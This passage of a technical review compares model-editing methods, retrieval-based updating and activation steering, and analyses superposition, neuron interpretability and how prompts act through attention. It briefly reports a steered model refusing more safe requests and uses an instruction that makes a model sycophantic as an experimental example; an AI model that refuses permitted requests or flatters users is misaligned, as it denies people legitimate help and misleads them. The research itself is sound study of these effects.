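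This comparison is imperfect because Cohen and colleagues filtered the tests separately for each method, keeping only edits that worked on the direct question and test questions that the model could answer beforehand. ROME and the prompt therefore did not face exactly the same edits, and the scores leave out failures on the direct question. Still, the filter is unlikely to explain a 29-point gap, and newer editors also have trouble with the same benchmark. Huang and colleagues tested five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The editors made 58 to 68 percent of the implied changes and broke 54 to 71 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same.

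Another 2023 benchmark, *MQuAKE*, from Zhong, Wu and colleagues, tests longer chains of facts. A two-step question about the relocated tower might ask for the mayor of the city where it stands. The main set has 1,000 cases each for two, three and four steps, according to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), and includes three wordings of every question. A second set has 1,868 cases based on real changes, such as a new head of state.

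When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-J about single facts from these real changes, every editing method except fine-tuning scored almost perfectly. On the multi-step questions, the edited models did much worse than the model had done before the edits, and making more edits at once lowered the scores further. The edited models improved substantially when they wrote out the intermediate facts before answering, which suggests that the new fact was available but the models had trouble using it without first writing it out.

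### Why older edits looked almost perfect

ROME did very well in early tests on direct questions. Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL with 10,000 records from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent for the unedited model.

Part of the explanation is teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer while testing each later one. Suppose the new answer is "William Walker Scranton" and each name is one token. The evaluator first checks whether the model predicts "William". Whatever the model predicted, the evaluator then adds "William" to the text and checks for "Walker", then adds "Walker" and checks for "Scranton". The model gets help with every token after the first, and the test stops at the end of the answer.

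In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let edited models write freely instead. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. After an edit that made William Walker Scranton the child of Kanye West, it began "William Walker, but that's not his real name" and went on to discuss a character in a film. Teacher forcing would have counted the first two names as correct and supplied them before the model predicted the third.

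Another edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is a son of Oedipus. The model's answer began with "Dagobert?" but immediately expressed doubt about that name, described Eteocles as a Frankish king and ended with Clovis I. A test that checks only the first word would count this edit as a success.

Some evaluations are even more lenient. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EtCon* that researchers often count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. A third answer might still be more probable than both.

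In early tests, researchers also usually tested each edit separately, restoring the original model before the next. Someone keeping a model up to date would make the edits one after another. Ren and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, edited with ROME and tested with free generation, gave the right answer 80 percent of the time after one edit, 73 percent after 10, 43 percent after 20 and 2 percent after 50. With MEMIT, accuracy was still 71 percent after 500 edits but had fallen to zero by 1,000.

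The difference between 99.8 percent and 80 percent reflects a different model as well as a stricter test, so we can't attribute all of it to teacher forcing. The fall from 80 percent to 2 percent is easier to interpret, because only the number of edits changed. Ren and colleagues propose that small weight changes can overwhelm the model's normal signals in directions where those signals are very weak, and that this damage builds up.

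### Weight edits against retrieved text

Thousands of updated facts would be too many to put in every prompt. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) proposed Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a form of in-context editing that keeps the new facts as text in a separate store. When a question arrives, a search tool fetches the facts that look most relevant, and the model judges whether they bear on the question. If they do, they go into the prompt with the question. Otherwise, the model answers without them.

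Ren and colleagues compared SCR with a wide range of editors on six models. They used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge whether the free answers meant the same as the correct ones. Its verdicts agreed with human judgments in 96 percent of 250 cases. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after a sequence of zsRE edits:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
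|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.36 | 6.47 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.00 | 35.00 | 8.00 | 7.62 | 24.16 |
| GRACE | 38.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.03 | 15.13 |
| SCR | 90.00 | 90.00 | 15.50 | 45.26 | 60.19 |

Reliability is accuracy on the edited question itself, and generalization is accuracy on a reworded version. Both are needed to judge an edit. GRACE, which stores altered activations outside the weights and inserts them when a matching question appears, scored 38 on reliability and 3 on generalization, so it had mostly tied the new answer to one phrasing.

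AlphaEdit answered almost half of the direct questions correctly, but on the indirect questions that measure portability, it scored only about three points above the unedited model. SCR answered 45 percent of the indirect questions correctly. The editing methods also do poorly on portability after a single edit, before any damage has built up. On Llama 3.1 8B, ROME and AlphaEdit each answered at least 80 percent of the direct questions correctly after one edit but scored about 10 percent on portability.

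The locality scores in the table measure whether the model answers unrelated questions correctly, not whether those answers stayed the same, so even an unedited model can score below 100. The small model gets most of these questions wrong before editing and scores 15.50. SCR leaves that score unchanged, so it did no measurable harm to accuracy, while AlphaEdit lowers it by about half, to 8.00.

Ren and colleagues also checked whether answers to unrelated questions matched those of the unedited model word for word. After sequential edits, GRACE reproduced all of the answers exactly, SCR 45.96 percent, and AlphaEdit 1.31 percent. SCR probably changed so many because its relevance check often let an unnecessary fact into the prompt.

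The ranking was similar on other models. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the whole zsRE set of more than 1,000 facts, AlphaEdit averaged 35.48 and SCR 55.60. On a second set of false facts, taken from the database Wikidata, they averaged 16.39 and 59.14. AlphaEdit's one clear success was in preserving mathematical ability. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 53.12 percent on a group of mathematics tests, compared with 53.47 before editing and zero with ROME.

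SCR lets the model read the new fact, while edited models have to recall it, which could give SCR an unfair advantage. Ren and colleagues tested this by giving edited models the same retrieved text. After AlphaEdit had applied the whole zsRE set of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the text greatly improved the edited model's portability, to 26.8, but the unedited model scored 46.4 with the same text. Editing the weights first made the model worse at using the text. With only 10 edits, the gap was much smaller: the edited model scored 43.6 and the unedited model 47.9.

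All three of SCR's designers are also authors of this comparison, so independent evidence is useful. Li and colleagues, who were developing their own weight editor, also found that older editors do badly after 1,000 edits when the model generates its answers freely. Llama 3 8B gave the new answer 0.1 percent of the time when edited with MEMIT and 18.7 percent with AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues had found 74 percent for AlphaEdit after 1,000 edits on the closely related Llama 3.1. AlphaEdit's sensitivity to its settings may explain some of the difference. When Ren and colleagues changed one setting, its reliability on the whole zsRE set fell from 67 to 37 percent.

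### What retrieval costs, and where it goes wrong

Retrieval adds work to every question. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 stored facts, SCR took 1.75 seconds to answer a question and AlphaEdit took 0.83. But AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds per edit, while adding a fact to SCR's store took almost no time. Editing in 1,000 facts would therefore take nearly four hours, and saving about 0.9 seconds per question would make up for that after roughly 15,000 questions. A popular service could receive that many in minutes, though a private user might never ask so many.

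The search can also fetch the wrong fact. With 1,000 facts in the store, SCR answered 76 percent of the direct questions correctly when it fetched one fact per question, and 91 percent when it fetched five. Fetching ten did slightly worse than five. A larger store also makes the search harder. When SCR fetched three facts at a time, its reliability fell from 97 percent with 10 stored facts to 84 percent with the whole zsRE set. This decline is much gentler than ROME's, but reliability still falls as the number of facts grows, even when they are kept as text.

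Irrelevant text in the prompt can also reduce accuracy. On the Wikidata facts, Llama 2 7B answered 29.68 percent of the unrelated questions correctly without any edits and 11.63 percent with SCR. Llama 3.1 8B lost less than two percentage points in the same test. Perhaps the older model was worse at picking out relevant facts, or more easily misled by irrelevant ones.

These failures come from the retrieval system, not from in-context editing itself. In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues put the right fact in the prompt before every question, so retrieval errors could not affect the results. Their scores measure how well a model uses a fact it has been given, while SCR's scores also depend on whether the system retrieves the right fact.

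### Newer editors

If edited models tend to start with the right answer and then abandon it, one remedy is to train them on complete answers. EtCon, short for "Edit then Consolidate", does this in two stages. For each new fact, the model writes its own reasoning, and Li and colleagues replace the answer at the end with the new one. They fine-tune selected feed-forward layers on this text, and the training stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion.

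The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several complete answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer scores well if it ends with the new fact, leaves out irrelevant material and doesn't contradict itself. When Li and colleagues removed the score for consistency, the model often gave the new answer and then took it back.

After 1,000 sequential zsRE edits on Llama 3 8B, EtCon answered 73.5 percent of the direct questions correctly, compared with 18.7 percent for AlphaEdit. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 38.6 to 30.2 percent. After 3,000 edits, EtCon still answered 58.2 percent of the direct questions correctly. Adding the reinforcement learning stage to AlphaEdit raised its score from 18.7 to 50.4 percent, but adding it to an unedited model raised the score only from 2.8 to 5.2 percent. The weight edits and the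 reinforcement learning therefore both seem necessary.

Li and colleagues did not compare EtCon with a prompt or with retrieved text. SCR reached 84.8 percent reliability with 1,000 facts in Ren and colleagues' tests, but these used a slightly different model and a different judge. The scores for EtCon and SCR suggest that the gap on direct questions has become fairly small, though only a test under the same conditions could confirm this. EtCon also requires much more training than ROME, which uses a single formula, so it loses some of the speed and precision that made weight editing attractive.

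Huang and colleagues try to improve the edit itself with Joint Neighborhood Optimization, which chooses the new values for a fact and its consequences together. The method penalises changes more heavily when their keys resemble those of facts that should stay the same, and rejects an edit if the planned values don't produce the right words. They report improvements of at least 7 percent on RippleEdits, both in making the implied changes and in protecting other facts.

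Indirect questions remain difficult even with EtCon. On a version of MQuAKE with one edit per question, the model edited with EtCon answered 24.2 percent of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 13.9 percent with AlphaEdit. Before the edits, the model answered 69.1 percent of the same kind of question correctly.

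## Superposition and the side effects of an edit

ROME changes a matrix so that one key produces a new value, but the model uses the same matrix for every other key. If the keys of two facts overlap, editing one fact also changes the output for the other. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) calculate how large this change is and argue that superposition is the fundamental reason models fail after many edits. Overlapping features could also explain why steering a model towards one concept often brings in others.

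### How interference adds up

Edit number i changes the matrix in the way described earlier:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + Λᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ

Suppose someone makes n edits, and let kⱼ be the key of a fact that nobody wanted to change. Its output starts as W₀kⱼ and ends as Wₙkⱼ. Each edit has added one term to the matrix, so the difference is a sum over all n edits:

Wₙkⱼ − W₀kⱼ = Σᵢ Λᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ

Let δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ, which is the change that edit i makes to the output for its own key. Substituting the formula for Λᵢ gives:

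Wₙkⱼ − W₀kⱼ = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ / (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkᵢ

The number p is the overlap between the two keys. Its numerator is the edit detector's reading for the unrelated key, and its denominator is the detector's reading for the edited key. The unrelated fact receives the whole edit when the overlap is 1 and none of it when the overlap is 0. An edit requires a nonzero δᵢ, so it avoids side effects only when the overlap is 0.

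The same sum, taken over only the later edits, gives the damage to a fact that someone edited earlier. Every other edit therefore interferes with the first one, and none interferes with the last.

Keys vary much more in some directions than in others, and the matrix C corrects for this. Whitening multiplies each key by C^(−1/2), which rescales the space so that keys from ordinary text vary equally in every direction. Hu and colleagues show that p is the dot product of the two whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the edited key after whitening.

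For example, suppose C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first number in a key is usually about ten times as large as the second. The keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) then point in almost the same direction. Whitening divides the first number by 10, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are at right angles, so their overlap is zero and editing one fact does not change the other.

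If C is the identity matrix, whitening changes nothing. With an edit at the key (1, 0), the unrelated key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so its output changes by 0.6 times as much as the edited key's output. The key (0, 1) has zero overlap, so its output doesn't change.

Real overlaps are usually much smaller, but their effects can add up over many edits. Suppose 1,000 edits of equal size each overlap with an unrelated key by 0.01. If they all push the key's output in the same direction, it moves by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 times the size of one edit, which would probably destroy the fact stored under that key. If the overlaps have random signs, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical total is √1,000 × 0.01, or about 0.3 times the size of one edit.

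### Measured overlaps

Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps between 128 facts in 11 models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. They found non-zero overlaps in every layer of every model. That alone is weak evidence of superposition, because keys that pointed in random directions would also overlap slightly, typically by about 0.01 in a space with 10,000 dimensions.

Most of the measured overlaps were close to zero. A few were large, but bigger models had fewer of these. In the first layer, the twentieth-highest overlap was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues mainly rely on kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near the centre and a few lie far out. Kurtosis rose with model size within each family, but it does not directly measure interference, because it would stay the same if every overlap were ten times as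 large.

The largest overlaps may occur because the subjects end in the same letters or digits, as they do in every pair with complete overlap. In the first layer of GPT-J, the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky have an overlap of 1.00. Hu and colleagues suggest that models treat closely related facts alike, but "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also have an overlap of 1.00, as do the French names "Pierre Trabaud" and "Patrick Rambaud".

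GPT-J runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, so its first feed-forward part receives only the embedding of the current token. Two subjects with the same last token must therefore have the same key there, even if their meanings differ. These pairs are probably weak evidence of how the model stores facts, and editors normally change later layers, where keys depend on the whole name. Kurtosis was generally lower in those layers, which Hu and colleagues interpret as stronger superposition.

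Hu and colleagues also found that the overlaps average about zero, which is closer to the example with random signs than to the one where every edit pushes the same way. Yet they conclude that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. That would happen only if the edits kept pushing an unrelated fact in a consistent direction, which the overlaps alone don't show.

### Gradual damage and sudden failure

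When Hu and colleagues repeatedly edited GPT-J with ROME, the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell gradually until it forgot them. But in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that a sudden failure follows this gradual decline. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using four random sets of 1,000 facts. At first, new edits succeeded almost every time, while accuracy on neighbouring facts slowly fell. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget nearly all the earlier edits and left it unable to do ordinary language tasks.

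On average, the disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. The interference formula shows why this would be so harmful. If δ is 400 times its usual size, even an overlap of 0.01 moves an unrelated output by four times the size of a usual edit. The formula doesn't explain why an edit would be that large, though.

AlphaEdit provides an indirect test of the theory. It keeps weight changes out of the directions that protected keys occupy, so the keys' overlap with the edit is close to zero. Models edited this way keep working through far more edits than models edited with ROME, as the theory predicts. But they still answer few questions correctly about the consequences of an edit. Ren and colleagues' tests found this after just one edit, before any interference could build up.

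Overlap between keys can also be useful. An edit carries over to a reworded question only if both wordings produce similar keys. If every wording had its own perpendicular key, edits would cause no interference, but an editor would have to change each wording separately. Keys should therefore overlap only where the answers should change together, which is much harder to achieve than removing all overlap.

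### Changes in rarely used directions

Ren and colleagues explain the damage through the outputs of a feed-forward layer rather than its keys, and call their theory the dimensional collapse hypothesis. They ran 100,000 pieces of web text through each model and found the directions in which the layer's outputs varied most and least. In some directions the outputs hardly vary, so even a small edit may cause an unusually large change there.

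Each direction has a singular value σ_k, and outputs typically extend a distance of σ_k/√n along it, where n is the number of samples. (Here k is the number of a direction, not a key.) If an edit moves an output by c_k in that direction, its relative size is:

R_k = |c_k| / (σ_k/√n) = √n|c_k| / σ_k

Suppose outputs usually extend 10 units in one direction and 0.01 in another, and an edit adds 0.1 in both. R_k, the size of the edit relative to the usual output, is 0.01 in the first direction and 10 in the second, so the edit is much larger than the normal signal only in the second. Ren and colleagues suggest that later layers pass on such distortions and that repeated edits make them worse.

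Some directions are very weak. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is 194 and the smallest is about 0.000003. But "collapse" is a strong word for the overall pattern. The effective rank estimates how many directions the outputs use substantially. In five of the seven layers that Ren and colleagues list for this model, it is between 75 and 80 percent of the 4,096 available. It drops to 50 percent in the second-to-last layer and 25 percent in the last.

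A large R_k also doesn't mean that a direction matters. If later layers don't use a direction, an edit can multiply the signal there many times without affecting the answer. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

Their own measurements suggest that an R_k above 1 is a poor warning sign of serious damage. After one AlphaEdit edit on Llama 3.1 8B, R_k was above 1 in more than 99.9 percent of directions in all six layers they measured. Yet the closely related DeepSeek model kept almost all of its mathematical ability after 100 AlphaEdit edits.

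The measurements also don't distinguish good editing methods from bad ones. In layers 10 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit changed the outputs by the same average amount, to two decimal places. This is odd because the three methods change the weights differently, and something other than the edits may have contributed to the result.

Another test by Ren and colleagues suggests instead that serious failure comes when edits disturb the strongest directions, which the model uses most. They compared the main directions in layer 30 before and after editing, with 1 meaning full agreement. For the ten strongest directions, agreement was still 0.971 after 10 ROME edits but only 0.274 after 20, and accuracy on the edited facts fell sharply over roughly the same period. With AlphaEdit, agreement was still 0.973 after 1,000 edits. Across the 2,000 strongest directions,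 many of them fairly weak, agreement swung between almost zero and 0.94 within the first few AlphaEdit edits, but the model kept working.

Ren and colleagues also checked whether models did worse as R_k grew. They used rank correlation, where −1 means that performance always falls as R_k rises:

| Measure | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | −0.86 | −0.96 | −0.20 |
| Generalization | −0.86 | −0.42 | 0.64 |
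| Locality | −0.91 | −0.73 | 0.03 |
| Portability | −0.86 | −0.81 | 0.35 |

The correlations are strong for ROME and most are strong for MEMIT, but none of the four for AlphaEdit is statistically significant. Even the strong correlations don't show that R_k causes the failures, because R_k rises and performance falls as the number of edits grows. Anything else that increased with each edit would show a similar correlation.

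### Side effects of steering

Steering doesn't change the weights, but overlap can still cause side effects. Suppose d is the direction of a second feature, and the model reads how active it is by taking a dot product. After steering, that reading is:

d · (h + αz) = d · h + α(d · z)

If both vectors have length 1 and an overlap of 0.05, steering along the first with a strength of 20 raises the reading on the second by 1, which could be enough to switch that feature on. A strong push may shift thousands of features, most of them only slightly. ROME's detector at least limits an edit to similar keys, whereas a fixed steering vector acts on every token it is added to.

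Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) found side effects consistent with this explanation in Claude 3 Sonnet. The study tested 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Even within that range, raising the strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent, although the feature did not necessarily respond to text about age.

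Raising a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while raising a feature specifically about immigration increased it by only 3.9. Other features worked as intended. Raising one for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias on all nine social dimensions tested, with no loss of accuracy on the bias questions.

Superposition is only one possible explanation for the abortion result. In ordinary text, people who oppose abortion may be more likely to oppose immigration, and a model that has learned this will connect the two opinions even if their features are perpendicular. A prompt could trigger the same connection. In a small preliminary test, Anthropic found that prompts on these subjects were about as specific as feature steering.

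Related opinions are a less plausible explanation for the side effects in a later test. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used SAE features to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests. The steered model also refused more safe requests and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question in those tests, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. Steering had damaged something else, but the scores alone can't show whether overlapping features were responsible.

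Inaccurate features can also cause side effects. The title of Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt's (2026) paper on feature extraction and steering, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, gives an example. If a feature labelled "coffee" also activates on coffins, steering with it may have surprising effects because the label is wrong or the SAE has not separated the concepts. To attribute the side effects to superposition, researchers would have to show that they grow with the measured overlap between features.

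### Would cleaner neurons help?

A neuron in a feed-forward layer is one of the numbers computed between the layer's two matrices. Many researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

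Cammarata thinks that many apparently mixed neurons simply respond to more things as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might assume the neuron detected two unrelated things.

Other work in 2026 also supports using neurons as features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. They describe most neurons as having one dominant function but found some with mixed functions.

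How far this extends to other models is still unclear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9 percent limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Neurons with a clear function are easier to study, but a large model may still use very many of them at once.

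In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about who wrote one of the Gospels and text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts.

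Keys can overlap even when each neuron responds to only one thing. A key is the list of all the neuron activations in a layer, so two keys overlap whenever their facts share active neurons. Imagine three neurons that respond only to Paris, towers and museums, respectively. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 1, 0) and the Louvre has (1, 0, 1). Both keys include the Paris neuron, so with C as the identity matrix the overlap is 0.5, and an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location would also apply half of its change to the Louvre. The overlap would be zero only if the two facts used separate neurons, and Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that facts often share neurons.

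The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several things without superposition, for example if the features are perpendicular but don't line up with individual neurons. Evidence against neurons that respond to several things therefore weakens one of the original arguments for superposition, but it doesn't settle whether features overlap.

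The residual stream leaves even less room for perpendicular directions. Each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and every neuron adds a fixed vector to a stream of only 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 of those vectors could be perpendicular to one another, however clear each neuron's function is. Steering acts on this stream, so it would still have side effects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons' output vectors steer about as well as trained methods do. Neurons with clear functions may therefore make good steering vectors easier to find without making them more precise.

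### Prompts use overlapping features too

If a model stores its features in superposition, they also overlap when it reads a prompt. An instruction to mention baseball acts through the same residual stream as a steering vector for baseball. Superposition can therefore explain why interventions have side effects, but it does not by itself explain why prompts have fewer.

Steering could cause more side effects than prompting because of how the model handles overlap between features. Training rewards accurate predictions, which favors low interference between features that often occur together in text. For example, the model can learn to ignore weak readings of a feature. A prompt produces combinations of features through the model's own layers, which developed alongside these safeguards. A steering vector may be strong enough to push many readings above the level that the model normally ignores.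 This account is plausible, but it depends on what the model has learned as well as on the overlap.

Superposition explains more about weight edits. Putting a new fact in the prompt doesn't change the weight matrix, so a thousand facts in a separate store can't interfere with one another through the weights. This helps explain why retrieval holds up much better than ROME over long sequences of edits, but not why prompts do better on indirect questions even after one edit.

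If overlap were the main reason for prompting's lead, that lead should shrink as models grow, because Hu and colleagues found weaker overlap in larger models. In AxBench, the prompt's lead over the ReFT-r1 vector instead grew with model size, and its lead over RePS vectors did not shrink between 9B and 27B. This comparison is indirect, because Hu and colleagues measured the keys of facts in other models, not the features people use for steering. But it suggests that larger models benefit from prompts in a way that has little to do with how much their features overlap.

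## What an instruction does to activations, token by token

The model's learned skill at using context may explain why prompts work so well, since superposition does not. A prompt can affect later tokens only through attention. Training has tuned how much the prompt affects each token, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same thing at every token.

### How one attention head mixes in an instruction

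Suppose an instruction P comes before a text X. At some token of X, let sⱼ be the match score that an attention head gives to token j. The head weights each value vⱼ by exp(sⱼ) and divides by the total weight. Let Z_P be the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the instruction and Z_X the same sum over the text. The output is:

o = (Σ_P exp(sⱼ)vⱼ + Σ_X exp(sⱼ)vⱼ) / (Z_P + Z_X)

If the head could attend only to the instruction, its output would be the first sum divided by Z_P. Call this o_P. With only the text, it would be the second sum divided by Z_X, or o_X. Replacing the two sums with Z_P·o_P and Z_X·o_X gives:

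o = (1 − w)·o_X + w·o_P

w = Z_P / (Z_P + Z_X)

Here w is the share of the token's attention that goes to the instruction. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) derived this identity for learned prefixes, but it also holds for ordinary text. The instruction changes the head's output by w·(o_P − o_X), so the output doesn't change at tokens where w is zero.

Take two tokens with the same o_X = (2, 0) and the same o_P = (0, 4), but different values of w:

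| Token | w | Output without the instruction | Output with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0.4) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| Second | 0.75 | (2, 0) | (0.5, 3) | (−1.5, 3) |

The second change is 7.5 times as large as the first, but a steering vector adds the same amount to both tokens. If it adds the average of the two changes, (−0.85, 1.7), the change at the first token is more than four times what the prompt would have produced, and the change at the second is little more than half. Raising the steering strength improves the match at the second token but worsens it at the first.

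Large differences in w are easy to produce because attention exponentiates the scores. If the instruction's scores rise by 3.3 relative to the text's, w rises from 0.1 to 0.75.

In a real model, o_P also varies from token to token. Given an instruction to mention baseball and be brief, one token may attend mostly to "baseball" and another mostly to "brief", so the instruction changes the head's output in different directions for the two tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* proves that a single added vector can still match a prompt's effect on a head for some family of token states, but the match can fail outside that family.

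The identity applies separately in every head and layer. After the first layer, the text's own keys and values reflect the instruction, so o_X differs from its value without a prompt. The total effect is therefore much harder to write down than the effect on one head, but researchers can measure it.

### The measured pattern

Heyman and Vandeputte did so in *Steer Like the LLM*, published in May 2026. They first had a model answer a question with an instruction in the prompt, for example one that made it sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with the user). They then ran the same question and answer through the model without the instruction. Both runs contain the same answer tokens, so they could subtract the activations one token at a time:

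Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction)

The length of Δᵢ measures how strongly the instruction affects token i at that layer. At layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, it was large at some tokens and near zero at others. The effect was strongest at sentence markers and at branching points, where the answer could become more or less sycophantic. Other traits and models showed similar variation.

Part of this pattern may come from the method, because the run without the instruction still includes the sycophantic answer up to the current token. In one example, a user complains that holidays have become too commercial, and the answer opens by praising the passion behind the user's words. After that opening, the model can predict more flattery even without the instruction, so the difference may shrink. The instruction may therefore have influenced parts of the answer where Δᵢ is small, through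 the words already generated.

The effect also varies from layer to layer. Heyman and Vandeputte separated what each layer added from what earlier layers had added, and found that layers that added something at many tokens alternated with layers that added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier research had found best for steering was the last one with a large contribution or the one right after it. Steering with a vector at a single layer seems to work best where most of the prompt's effect has already accumulated.

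They also measured how closely steering reproduces the prompted activations, on a scale where an unsteered model has an error of 1. Methods that steered at one layer had errors above 1 at that layer, so they left the activations further from the prompted ones than if the model had not been steered. In later layers the error fell below 1, and the changes from a constant vector began to resemble the prompt's uneven pattern, as the model's own layers partly corrected the mismatch. They then trained replacement models that vary the steering strength from token to token.

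### An instruction as a temporary weight edit

Context can also be described as a change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the fact that an instruction changes what attention passes to the feed-forward layer. Let W be that layer's first matrix, a the vector it receives at some token without the instruction, and a′ the vector it receives with it. Leaving out the residual stream for simplicity, the instruction changes the matrix's output from Wa to Wa′. The following update has the same effect:

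ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², multiplying the updated matrix by a gives:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′

Someone could therefore delete the instruction, add ΔW to the weights, and get the same output at that token. ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix, like the edit in ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It is the smallest change to W that produces Wa′ from a.

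Dherin and colleagues extend the result to full transformers with residual streams, where the context also acts like an added vector, much as steering does. In a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, the outputs of the patched layers matched those of the ordinary run to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers other token positions, where the update also has rank one.

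ΔW depends on a and a′, which differ from token to token, so prompts and edits are not interchangeable. For example, suppose W is the identity matrix and two tokens both have a = (2, 0), but the required output is (1.8, 0.4) for the first and (0.5, 3) for the second. No fixed matrix can produce both outputs from the same input. Real tokens rarely have identical inputs, but a long text contains far more tokens than one matrix can match exactly. A prompt in effect makes the model compute a new update at every token, while ROME computes one update and applies it to all of them.

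A fixed edit can still approximate a prompt over a narrow range of inputs. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact updates for up to 100 queries and fitted one matrix to all of them. In a one-layer model trained on regression problems, this matrix worked better on new queries as the number of fitted queries grew. All the queries came from the same simple task, so the experiment doesn't show that one matrix could replace an instruction in open conversation.

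Dherin and colleagues suggest that steering vectors and factual edits act on the same mechanism a model uses to adapt to its context. Their formula, which expresses an instruction's effect as a rank-one weight update, is weak support for this on its own. Any change in a matrix's output for a single input can be written as a rank-one update, whatever caused the change. The formula also holds exactly for any weights, including those of an untrained network, whose output is nonsense.

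### Where the skill comes from

Training makes the update useful. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, and the right prediction often depends on text much earlier. A letter that opens in French usually continues in French, and a story that introduces a doctor will probably use the word "doctor" again. Training adjusts the query and key matrices so that later tokens attend to the earlier words that help predict what follows, and it adjusts the other matrices to use the information attention brings in.

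Instruction training rewards a model for applying an instruction where it matters and writing normally elsewhere. Models usually get no comparable training with vectors added to their activations.

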